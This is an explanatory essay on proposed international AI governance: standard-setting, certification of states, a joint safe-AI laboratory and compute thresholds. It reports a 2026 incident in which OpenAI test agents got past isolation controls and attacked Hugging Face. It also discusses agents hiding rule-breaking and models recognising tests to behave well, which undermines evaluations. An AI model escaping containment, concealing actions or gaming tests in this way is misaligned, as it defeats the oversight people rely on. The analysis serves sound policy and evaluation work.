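# A global body for AI safety: setting standards, developing safe AI, enforcing bans and building governance-support systems

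## What a global AI safety body would be for

A global AI safety body is a proposed international organisation that would stop states and companies from building or using dangerous AI. None existed in late 2026. Some proposals would only have it write safety rules and check that developers follow them. Others would also give it its own laboratory, or the power to shut down forbidden projects anywhere in the world. The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative, a small non-governmental project, published one of the more explicit lists of functions in 2024, and its four headings cover much of what other proposals ask for.

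### The basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, so a system at the frontier one year may fall well behind it the next. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a paper by Robert Trager of the University of Oxford and many co-authors, describes these systems as able to perform a wide range of tasks, which distinguishes them from a program that only plays chess.

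Developers train such a system by running an enormous number of calculations on data to gradually adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. Its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication. An outsider who knows the hardware can estimate the total. For example, ten thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second will complete about 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a hundred days (about 8.6 million seconds).

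A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule or ban applies. Thresholds are attractive because officials can count chips and days of training before anyone knows what the finished model can do. But the amount of compute is only a rough guide to danger. In *Vision into Action Senate AI Roadmap*, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, recommended thresholds that use training compute along with other factors.

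Superintelligence, in the strict sense, is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. Many people use the word for less capable AI. The campaign group ControlAI, in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, warns of AI that can surpass human intelligence "across many domains", and American officials in 2026 also use the word loosely.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. A system that worked around every attempt to switch it off would qualify, whatever its aims. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI uses nearly the same definition in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026): humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The UN General Assembly established the 40-member panel in August 2025.

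A regime is the set of rules, institutions and practices that states use to govern something together. It may or may not include an organisation with a staff and a budget. For example, states control nuclear material through a regime of treaties and export rules, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends inspectors, is an organisation within that regime. So a person can accept that AI needs international rules and still doubt that it needs a new agency.

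### The case for acting globally

The case for a global AI safety body starts with harm that crosses borders. The Partnership on AI observes in Just Security that many AI agents (systems that carry out tasks for a user, while a chatbot only answers questions) operate online, so their actions and the resulting harms easily spread from one country to another. It concludes that national governments can hardly manage such risks alone.

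Competition makes the danger worse because each developer gains by moving first. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) describes AI development as a nearly unregulated race between companies and between countries. The *AI Action Plan* (2024), a set of proposals for policymakers, says that executives and staff at the leading laboratories have publicly acknowledged the danger, but that competitive pressure still pushes them to put capability ahead of safety and security.

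A simplified example shows how these two facts combine. Suppose ten states each host an AI developer. A state that lets its developer race gains 10 units of wealth and power but adds 30 units of expected harm, 3 to each of the ten states. Whatever the other nine do, a state is 7 units better off racing than holding back. Yet if all ten race, each gains 10 and suffers 30, a net loss of 20. A state that holds back alone loses 27, because it gains nothing and still suffers the harm from the other nine.

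Advocates of a global body stress that last case most. Rufo Guerreschi, the activist who founded the Initiative, argues that a perfectly safe AI from one laboratory would not matter unless every frontier laboratory had to adopt the same method. He adds that a perfect treaty among 100 states would not matter without the United States and China. UN Secretary-General António Guterres gave governments another reason to act in July 2026, when he told them that the longer AI advances without shared rules, the less say they will have in the outcome (UN News, 2026).

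The case for joint action is weaker when much of the harm falls on the state that hosts the developer. If half of the 30 units in the example fell on that state, it would lose 5 units by racing and would have reason to regulate even without a treaty. A government that firmly expected its own developer to cause a catastrophe at home would not need foreign inspectors to persuade it to step in. It would need other states' cooperation only to stop *their* developers. The case is therefore strongest where the harm falls mostly abroad, or where governments are unsure of the danger and fear a rival more than the technology. I suspect the second condition describes much of current politics.

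The need for joint action does not by itself establish the need for a new organisation. *Introducing the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI* (Guerreschi, 2025) maintains that only a bold, federal intergovernmental organisation will do. But ten states could also escape the trap in the example by passing matching national laws, provided each could tell whether the others were enforcing theirs.

### The case for national law and competition

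Critics of a global authority can accept most of this and still prefer to rely on national governments, which already have courts, inspectors and police. The Future of Life Institute (2025) proposes that governments treat AI like other high-impact industries and impose binding safety standards, so that companies compete to meet them. Its earlier advice on the Senate roadmap included licensing the most advanced systems, requiring independent audits that could block a release, and making developers prove that their systems are suitable. A single legislature could enact all of that. If the country's market were large enough, foreign companies that wanted to sell there would have to comply too.

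A global authority would have to win agreement from governments that agree on little. Annalena Baerbock, president of the UN General Assembly, conceded at a summit in Geneva that the UN "is always the sum of 193 member states". In *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, Stokel-Walker (2026) took this as an admission of how hard the job is. All 193 states met in Geneva that month for a first session on AI governance, and the title of a Brookings briefing, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), reflects the mood. The authority could also become oppressive. Guerreschi acknowledges that many people would understandably rather gamble on superintelligence than accept a treaty that turned into an authoritarian order.

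Others doubt that the danger justifies any of this. Clément Delangue, who runs the AI model-sharing site Hugging Face, put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI close to zero and defended open models as part of the answer to the industry's risks (Exame, *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA*, 2026). Exame noted that this was his personal estimate and that nobody had measured such a rate.

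Countries can regulate faster through national law than through a global body, which would depend on national law for enforcement because it would have no police of its own. National law is weaker against developers beyond its reach. A country with a rich market can set rules for companies that want to sell there, but this does little about a military laboratory that sells nothing or a model whose weights anyone can already download. The main disagreement is over whether states would trust one another's enforcement without an outside check.

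### Why governments took up the matter in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and attacked Hugging Face, looking for a way to beat the test. The test measured hacking skill, and OpenAI was running it with reduced safeguards. OpenAI asked METR, a research institute, to review the events. METR found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that roughly 700 directly attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

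The review by METR and its partner, Redwood Research, covered only 7 to 13 July, as Fortune noted in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), and some of the activity left no record. Reuters later reported in *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, published by The Straits Times, that the agents had hijacked two user accounts and begun probing the site by 13 May. Outside researchers have also linked OpenAI's agents to activity on a dormant German wiki site. If they are right, this is a small instance of harm crossing a border.

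The UN's scientific panel devoted its first thematic brief to the attack. Its co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, said that three conditions for loss of control had occurred together outside a laboratory: a misaligned goal (one the developers did not intend), the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, and it said the immediate lesson was an ordinary one, that basic cybersecurity practices had been neglected. A competent national inspector might have caught that. The panel was more concerned that current training methods can produce agents that knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do, so safeguards designed today may fail against agents able to plan around them.

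On the day the brief appeared, 22 countries adopted a declaration that AI must remain under human direction. Guterres drew attention to a call for states to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI crosses certain capability thresholds, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. Verification means checking that other parties are keeping an agreement. The attack gave governments an actual event to discuss rather than a forecast, though it did not show that only a global organisation could have prevented it.

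### The four functions

The Initiative's 2024 text goes well beyond the institution that Guterres described. It gives the proposed organisation these four functions, in this order:

| Function | What it means | An example of a task |
|---|---|---|
| Setting global AI safety, security and privacy standards | Deciding what an AI system must satisfy before anyone may build, release or use it | Writing the tests that a new frontier model has to pass before release |
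| Enforcing global bans on unsafe AI development and use | Finding forbidden projects and making them stop | Establishing whether a data centre is training a model above a compute threshold, and ordering a halt |
| Developing safe AI at or near the world's leading level | Running a laboratory that states and companies own together | Training a powerful model that people can control, and sharing the proceeds among members |
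| Developing globally trusted governance-support systems | Building the communication, control and evidence-handling technology on which the organisation relies | Certifying the secure channel through which an inspector reports a violation |

The right-hand column gives only examples, and the Initiative's own wording is broader. For instance, its ban would cover research on dangerous AI as well as training and deployment. The Initiative would divide the work among three agencies of one organisation. It puts the cost of the laboratory at more than $15 billion.

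The functions depend on one another. Inspectors cannot enforce a ban until someone has defined what counts as unsafe, and a government accused of a violation will dispute the evidence if it distrusts the equipment that recorded it. The laboratory has a more political purpose. Standards and bans require states to give something up, but states might join the body to get a share in a leading AI laboratory.

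Other proposals contain much of the same list. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, sorts AI by risk. Low-risk systems would need no international rules, while higher-risk systems would need licences based on common safety standards. Very high-risk systems could exist only inside a joint international laboratory, and states would prohibit systems that threaten humanity until adequate safety measures existed. The Initiative's version is unusual in including governance-support systems, which it does because of its history.

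### Who made the proposal, and what became of it

The four-function scheme has almost no official standing. No government commissioned it, and the UN has given it no mandate. It came from the Trustless Computing Association, a Geneva-based non-profit that Guerreschi directs. According to *Towards a Global Governance of AI and Digital Communications*, the association's main project until 2023 was a certification body for highly secure computing. When the association turned to AI that year, it made the certification body one of the three agencies, responsible for governance-support systems.

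Guerreschi planned to bring a few states together at a summit in Geneva and have them call a treaty-drafting assembly modelled on the convention that wrote the US Constitution. In March 2024 the association held talks with the UN missions of four states in Africa and South America. That spring he published *Time to face defeat, renew and regroup, to come back stronger*. He wrote that seven states and three of the five largest American AI laboratories had shown some interest, but that he had persuaded only one small state, which he did not name. He postponed the summit, which had been planned for June. A preparatory meeting of speakers and advisers still took place on 12 June, partly online.

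The association next announced the summit for late November 2024. Its fact sheet, *Harnessing AI Risk Initiative*, set a target of three to seven member states by that December and at least 15 to 30 a year later. A subsequent appeal for money, Guerreschi's *Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI*, moved the summit again, to spring 2025, and raised nothing. His later accounts of the group's achievements include a tour of the United States and a 356-page memo, but no summit of states, and the members they list are ten non-governmental organisations. The group had told prospective members early on, in the *Open Call for the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative (v.3)* (2024), that neither the Initiative nor its coalition had legal status and that joining carried no legal obligation.

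Since September 2024 the work has continued mainly through the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, named after a 1946 American proposal to put nuclear technology under international control. The Coalition is an Italian non-profit with one full-time director and costs of about $7,500 a month. Its fundraising page lists $70,000 as the total raised, although Guerreschi mentions a further $45,000 award in a comment there.

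He has also changed his mind about where to start. In January 2025 he wrote that the world could not rely on the United States and China to define the treaty, but the Coalition now spends its effort on a dozen people who might persuade Donald Trump to lead one jointly with Xi Jinping. By late 2026 it claimed to have working channels to four of them.

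## Setting safety standards

The first function on the Initiative's list is to set safety standards, a phrase that covers four things. A measurement method is an agreed way to test an AI system, so that two laboratories testing it get comparable results. A management procedure is a way of running a company safely, including who reads a worrying test report and who can stop a release. A limit on acceptable risk defines how much danger is too much. A legal duty requires a developer, under threat of penalty, to use the method, follow the procedure or stay within the limit.

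Two governments could run the same test on an AI system, get the same score and still disagree about whether to allow it. The documents that standards organisations publish are also mostly voluntary until lawmakers refer to them in a regulation, as *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) explains.

### One rule from start to finish

Suppose states want to keep AI agents from breaking into computers that have nothing to do with their task. The scientific basis for a rule could be the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which established that some agents will do this. One incident gives little idea of how often it would happen, so evaluators need a test. They might build an imitation company network, give the agent a routine job there, and leave a poorly protected outside system within its reach. They would also have to record the agent's version,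 tools and instructions, and their definition of a break-in, because any of these can change the score. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) recommends that evaluators report such details.

Then someone has to choose the limit, say one break-in per 10,000 runs. No experiment can supply that number, because it depends on how much damage a break-in does and how much people want the agent, and governments may well judge those differently.

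To certify an agent, an independent evaluator runs the test, and a national regulator that accepts the evaluator's report licenses the agent for sale. An agent that fails may not go on the market, and a developer that releases it anyway pays a fine or loses its own licence. Technical committees can specify what records an agent must leave behind, as Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* points out, but governments decide who has to comply, who inspects and what the penalty is.

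### Who does what now

The most established technical body is SC 42, a joint committee of two private organisations, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). National delegations have equal votes. The committee has published documents on terminology, risk management and the robustness of neural networks, and has more recently turned to testing. Singapore put forward a standard for testing generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8, for the committee's April 2026 meeting, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026). The standard covers benchmarking (giving every system the same set of tasks) and red teaming (having testers try to make a system misbehave).

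Governments also test models themselves through AI safety institutes, which are state bodies with technical staff. Since 2024 these institutes have worked together in a network now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It changed its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* describes a change in mandate as well as name.

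The network has run three joint tests, the first in November 2024. The second covered how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third, apparently the latest, tested agents on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, and its results appeared in July 2025. UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, lists nine of the ten members as participants, all except the United States.

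The members have since focused more on written guidance. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* records their agreement that evaluations should have a clear purpose, be repeatable and state their uncertainty. They had not settled how to test a whole AI system, including its tools and software, rather than just the model, or how much to publish when the details of a test could help someone misuse a model. Around the time of a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, they completed their first best-practice document, which advises outside evaluators on choosing benchmarks, keeping results comparable and bringing out a model's full abilities. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises it.

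None of this gives the institutes a right to see a model. Britain's institute relies on voluntary agreements with developers, and in September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from it until an American review ended. Testing of the latest models had resumed by October, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The American government's tests of models' hacking ability are also voluntary (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*).

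The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how they can do so. Signing the code gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act, while those that refuse must show it by other means. The code leaves companies much of the choice over how much risk to accept, but they must define their limits in advance.

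The Singapore Consensus of 2026 is an agreement about research and sets no standards. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to it, among them employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei, all in a personal capacity. China does not belong to the network of institutes, so the Consensus is one of the few places where Chinese and American specialists have put their names to the same account of what safety tests can and cannot do. China is also active in formal standard-setting. It leads the drafting of 78 international AI standards, according to the newspaper 南方都市报 (*我国牵头制定78项人工智能国际标准，涉及数据治理、人机交互等关键领域*, 2026).

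No one sets AI risk limits for the whole world. The September 2026 declaration on human control of AI also called for mandatory testing before release and common standards, but the United States, China, Britain and France did not appear among the signatories, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Days later, Singapore's foreign minister proposed a UN convention on AI safeguards. He pointed to the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, for technical standards and to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for verification. In October, around 400 scientists called for an international body to set containment standards, which are rules for keeping a model under test away from outside networks (CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*).

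### Certifying states instead of companies

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack and colleagues set out a detailed plan for an International AI Organization (IAIO). States would set up the IAIO to write minimum standards and certify whole countries against them, while national regulators would continue to regulate the companies. The plan leaves out AI that a state builds for its military or intelligence services, because Trager and colleagues expect arms control to take much longer.

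To earn a certificate, a country would have to write the standards into its law and show that it could enforce them. The paper sketches three kinds of licence that such a law might require:

- **Models.** A developer planning to train a model above a compute threshold would tell the regulator beforehand what data, hardware and training procedure it would use. The developer or a third party would evaluate the risks.
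- **Companies.** A firm that trains large models would have to demonstrate good security and a record of following the rules.
- **Data centres.** The operator of a site with more than about 1,000 specialised chips would have to account for its chips, report the training of frontier models, and refuse to serve unlicensed firms.

The data-centre licence supports the other two, since a firm without a licence would struggle to rent enough chips to train anything large.

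Certified states would use trade to press other countries to get certified. They would refuse goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and they could also stop selling those countries advanced chips. Suppose countries A and B have certificates and country C does not. A phone maker in B that builds a language model from C into its phones can no longer sell them in A, so it looks for another model. C's developers lose customers in both markets and have a reason to press their own government to apply for a certificate.

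A stricter version would make these trade restrictions a condition of certification. Normally each state would rather have others bear the cost of punishing a violator, so the punishment may never come. If every member's law already contains the restrictions, they take effect unless governments act to remove them. However, launching such an agreement would require more political will, and the departure of one large market could lead others to leave.

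Certifying countries also helps to protect commercial and military secrets. International inspectors inside a leading laboratory could learn how it trains its models, which their home governments might want to know. Under this plan, only the laboratory's national regulator inspects it. But the IAIO may still need secret information to set its standards. If a company found a way to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the compute, the IAIO's threshold would be far too high, but explaining why would risk revealing the method. Trager and colleagues suggest that the IAIO could accept a recommended standard without the technical reasons, or restrict the information to a few staff, as the IAEA did with national intelligence. They admit that these measures probably would not solve the problem completely.

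Small countries could ask the IAIO to monitor companies for them, although their own courts would still have to punish offenders. The states with the most advanced AI industries might have reserved seats on the IAIO's board, as states with advanced nuclear technology do at the IAEA. The paper leaves open whether the IAIO should belong to the UN. It could also be a private non-profit like ICANN, which administers the internet's domain names without a founding treaty.

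### Lessons from aviation and banking

The plan borrows from bodies that already assess countries. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each government oversees its airlines and airports and publishes the results, but it cannot ground aircraft. The American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, judges for itself whether a country meets ICAO standards and can bar that country's airlines from the United States. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) does similar work on money laundering and the financing of terrorism. It compares a country's laws with 40 recommendations, then checks for 11 outcomes that show whether the laws work in practice. It puts countries with weak measures on a grey or black list.

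| | Aviation | Money laundering | The proposal for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses countries | ICAO | FATF | IAIO |
| What the assessment produces | A public compliance report | Grey and black lists | A certificate |
| Who acts on it | National regulators, which can bar a country's airlines | Governments and banks, which treat business with listed countries more cautiously | Certified states, which restrict trade in AI products and chips |
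| How a failure comes to light | Usually through a crash or a near miss | Often not at all | Perhaps only after release |

Trager and colleagues note that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, the year ICAO was founded, to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. This is weak evidence for audits, because aircraft, navigation and pilot training all improved in that time and ICAO began auditing states only in the 1990s. Their figures on compliance with FATF recommendations bear more directly on certification. The share of countries that complied rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. But compliance measures law and administration, and a country can pass every required law and still have a lot of money laundering. They acknowledge that trends in money laundering itself are hard to assess.

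The FATF is probably a better guide to AI than aviation is, since a dangerous flaw in AI can also stay hidden for a long time. Aviation standards are easier to enforce because a foreign airliner has to land somewhere and an official there can turn it away, while an AI model can arrive over the internet or inside another product. The paper acknowledges that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export rules would have to develop further to handle it.

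Audits can also bring help. After an ICAO audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train staff. A government that expects help has less reason to hide its weaknesses from the auditor.

### What testing can prove

A country's certificate means little if its regulator's tests cannot detect the danger. If the agent from the earlier example has a chance *p* of a break-in on each run, the chance of 100 runs without one is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰, which is about 5% when *p* = 3%. So evaluators who see no break-ins in 100 runs can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 3%, but not that it is zero. After *n* clean runs, the upper bound at that confidence level is roughly 3 divided by *n*.

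The limit in the example was one break-in per 10,000 runs. To show that the agent meets it, evaluators need enough clean runs to make (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ fall to 5%, which takes about 30,000. A single break-in would raise the requirement to about 47,000. If each run lasts an hour, 1,000 copies of the agent working at once would finish 30,000 runs in 30 hours. This is practical for simple tasks but less so for work that takes days. An agent that only just meets the limit would still cause about 100 break-ins per million runs.

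The arithmetic assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use. Repeating one scenario 30,000 times gives little information about any other scenario. People who want to misuse a system also choose their requests deliberately. Casper and Mindermann cite a competition in which participants found more than 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 commercial AI systems. A system may therefore be capable of worse behaviour than testers find.

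A model that recognises tests weakens even the 3% claim. Suppose the agent recognises a fraction *d* of its tests and always behaves well in those, but otherwise acts as it would in real use. Only the remaining tests provide any evidence, so the upper bound grows from 3/*n* to 3/(*n*(1 − *d*)):

| Clean runs | Upper bound if the agent recognises no tests | If it recognises 90% | If it recognises 99% |
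|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30% | No useful bound |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3% | 30% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

An agent that recognised every test could pass any number of them. Evaluators do not know how likely an agent is to recognise a test, so they cannot simply run more tests to compensate. When Apollo Research evaluated Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model's output mentioned the possibility of being in a test so often that Apollo did not consider the results reliable evidence of how well the model's aims matched its developer's. Evaluators can make tests more realistic and watch for suspicious behaviour, but Casper and Mindermann consider it unclear how reliably future systems will be able to recognise a well-designed test.

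### Objections and replies

These results give critics good reason to call the science too immature for international standards. Casper and Mindermann write that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. Yet some useful rules need very little measurement. For example, a rule that an agent under test must have no route to the internet does not depend on an estimate of its break-in rate. The Consensus notes that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. For risk limits, regulators could put the burden of proof on the developer and refuse a licence until the evidence is good enough. This works for ordinary systems, but if a model may recognise its tests, no amount of testing with current methods would be enough, and the rule would amount to a ban until better methods appeared.

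Industry could also capture the process. A few companies hold most of the technical knowledge, and industry already plays a large part in writing standards. MLCommons, an industry-backed consortium, reports that two of the ISO/IEC testing standards now refer to its benchmarks. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan their own standards body without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that it would set benchmarks for the three companies' existing public safety commitments. Those benchmarks would do little to address risks that none of the companies had promised to reduce.

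The usual safeguard is to separate the people who supply expertise from the people who judge. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (AI Evaluator Forum, 2026), which has more than 100 signatories, asks that evaluators working inside AI companies keep editorial control of their reports. AI companies should not own these evaluators, do other significant business with them or make payment depend on the findings. Voting rules can also help. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, gives equal votes to environmental, social and economic members. These protections are sensible, but an evaluator on a fixed fee may still want the company to hire it again. Public funding would address that incentive more directly.

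Slow procedure is a serious problem for ISO and IEC, which typically revise a standard every five years, though a committee can start a revision sooner. Because a smaller group of states can move faster than a global one, *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* proposes different groups for different work. Like-minded countries would agree on safety thresholds, a group including the United States and China would agree on plans for responding to incidents, and a worldwide membership would develop shared methods for studying how models work internally. Thresholds set by the small group would have less legitimacy, since countries outside it would have had no say in them.

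A standard acceptable to nearly every state may be too weak to matter. Trager and colleagues answer that the international standard would be a minimum, and that groups of states could ask more of their own companies and trading partners. Aviation works this way, with many countries adding their own safety requirements to ICAO's. But a weak minimum could still do harm, because world trade rules rely heavily on international standards to separate genuine safety measures from disguised protectionism. A country with much stricter rules than the IAIO's might have to defend them in a trade dispute, where its opponent could cite the IAIO standard as proof that they were unnecessary.

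## Developing safe AI in a joint laboratory

A country that holds its companies to strict safety standards may still want powerful AI, and a joint lab is one way to get it. Proposals for such a lab tend to merge three purposes. It could do safety research, supply its members with capable AI, or hold a monopoly on work too dangerous for anyone else to do. Each purpose calls for a different institution:

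| | Safety research | Supply of capable AI | Monopoly on dangerous work |
|---|---|---|---|
| What members gain | Methods for controlling AI | Access to strong models, and income from them | Protection from dangerous AI built elsewhere |
| Computing power | Enough to try methods on strong models | About as much as the leading companies have | Whatever its own research needs, since it has no lawful rivals |
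| Secrecy | Low for most results | High for model weights and trade secrets | Extreme |
| Other developers | Carry on as before | Become partners or competitors | Must stop above a set limit |
| States that have to take part | A few willing ones | Those with money and access to chips | Nearly all that could build frontier AI |

A research lab does the most good by publishing its findings, but a lab with a monopoly has to keep some of them secret. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) give an example in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any mental work that people can.) Suppose the lab's scientists find a way to get the same ability from a much smaller model. That would help safety, because the model would contain less that nobody understands. But anyone who applied the method to the largest existing models could make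 them far more capable. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore propose that the lab vet such research before sharing it, even with member states.

The lab closest to the research model is a non-profit that France, the Netherlands, Germany, Italy, Finland, Luxembourg and Poland launched on 2 December 2026. They announced more than €1 billion in resources for it, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*. Private partners pledged €800 million of this over five years, partly as computing time and engineering help. The lab aims for open science but has not settled its licences. Europe also wants the lab to reduce its reliance on American and Chinese suppliers, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

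The seven governments are considering giving the lab 100 million hours of chip time a year. If each chip performed 10¹⁵ operations a second, the yearly allowance would be 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is a large amount for research, but companies can use more on a single model.

### The Initiative's laboratory

In the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative's four-function scheme, the lab's main role is to supply safe AI. The Initiative's *Global Public Benefit AI Lab* (2024) proposes that the lab lead the world, or at least share the lead, in AI that people can control. Any state or AI company could join, and the member states would govern the lab. The first seven to join would get temporary financial and decision-making advantages.

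Most of the initial $15 billion or more would come through project finance, in which investors are repaid from the project's own income, as with a toll bridge. To reassure investors, states and companies would sign contracts to buy or license the lab's products before those products existed. Pension funds and sovereign wealth funds could also invest, with measures such as non-voting shares to limit their influence. The lab would earn money from licences, rented infrastructure, services and certificates of compliance. Selling certificates could create a conflict of interest, because the lab would also be developing AI and its competitors might need them.

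Private labs would contribute staff and part of their intellectual property in return for a share of revenue and permanent access to the joint lab's core technology. They could still develop and sell their own AI within safety limits. The Initiative hopes these terms would raise the private labs' market value. This is plausible for a lab that has fallen behind, but a leading lab would be giving valuable knowledge to a consortium that had yet to build anything.

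The Initiative would publish the source code of nearly all critical components, but not the weights of dangerous models. Selected state delegates and independent researchers would inspect those weights, under what the Initiative calls "translucent" oversight. This is modeled on a parliamentary committee that reviews secret intelligence work and reports to the public without revealing it. Staff would earn market salaries and be vetted more strictly than staff at the most critical nuclear and biological laboratories.

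### What it would cost in 2026

The Initiative expected the required investment to grow 5 to 10 times a year unless someone found a much more efficient kind of AI. At those rates, $15 billion in 2024 would become $375 billion to $1.5 trillion in 2026. Even at the lower rate, it would reach almost $1.9 trillion in 2027, about when the lab was supposed to become financially independent.

For comparison, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to invest a combined $725 billion or so in 2026, 77% more than the year before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. The lower projection is about half that sum, and the upper one is about double it. This spending by the four companies also covers ordinary cloud computing and data centres that will serve customers for years, so it greatly exceeds the cost of training frontier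 models.

The Initiative probably overestimated the growth rate. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research group's self-described work in progress, expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. The Initiative wrote of billion-dollar runs in 2024, so together the two figures imply growth of about 3.2 times a year. The table applies different rates to the original $15 billion:

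| Yearly growth | Where the rate comes from | Result for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.77 times | The four companies' increase from 2025 to 2026 | $47 billion |
| 3.2 times | Training runs of $1 billion in 2024 and $1 trillion in 2030 | $150 billion |
| 5 times | The Initiative's lower estimate | $375 billion |
| 10 times | The Initiative's upper estimate | $1.5 trillion |

To match the four companies' average investment, a lab would need about $180 billion a year, though it could manage with less if it trained models but served few customers. Either way, $15 billion is no longer enough to compete at the frontier, and the states whose support the Initiative sought could not have paid much more. The Initiative reported that the four states whose UN missions it consulted in 2024 had a combined GDP of $1.4 trillion and sovereign wealth funds of $130 billion.

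### Two designs for a monopoly

Under the MAGIC proposal, one highly secure facility would be the only place in the world where anyone could lawfully develop advanced AI. Member states would order cloud providers to block training runs above a compute threshold, which Hausenloy and colleagues suggested setting at 10²⁴ FLOP. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would reach that threshold in about 28 hours. Companies could still make narrow systems, such as those for analyzing medical images.

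The lab's researchers would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when the proposal appeared, and try to build equally capable versions that they could prove safe. If they succeeded, they would slowly move to stronger systems; otherwise, they would stop and wait for a scientific breakthrough. The first products would be scientific discoveries, perhaps in medicine, which the lab could share among members at little extra cost. *Taking control* (2023), which also recommends MAGIC, proposes that the lab research ways to control powerful AI under a worldwide cap on compute.

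Starting at GPT-4's level made more sense in 2023 than it does now, because companies have since trained much stronger models. A monopoly founded today would have to seize, lock away or tolerate systems more capable than its own. Hausenloy and colleagues also leave aside whether governments would agree to any of this.

Forethought's plan gives much more weight to what the United States might accept. It proposes an "Intelsat for AGI", named after the satellite consortium that the United States and its partners set up in 1964. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, along with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to chip production. China could join later, and Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make China more likely to do so.

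The organisation would hire one or more existing companies to build AGI and eventually superintelligence. It would pay for training runs perhaps 3 or 10 times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt, to gain enough of a lead to slow down at dangerous moments. The draft treaty would bar members from training a model above 10²⁷ FLOP unless the organisation approved and could check that the model would not become able to automate much of AI research. This threshold is a thousand times higher than MAGIC's, and the ten thousand chips would need more than three years to reach it.

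The two plans differ on speed. MAGIC's scientists would wait until they could prove a system safe. Forethought accepts that its project would bring AGI sooner, in exchange for more control over how it arrives.

### CERN and ITER as models

Advocates often compare a joint AI lab to CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, or to ITER, the experimental fusion reactor under construction in France. The Initiative puts ITER's cost at $20 billion and CERN's yearly budget at $1.2 billion. On those figures, the four American companies planned to invest about 36 times ITER's cost in a single year.

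States built these projects together because few wanted to pay for one alone and no company was offering to. Companies already fund AI development, so the argument for sharing costs is weak for the United States. It is much stronger for middle-sized countries that cannot match American spending.

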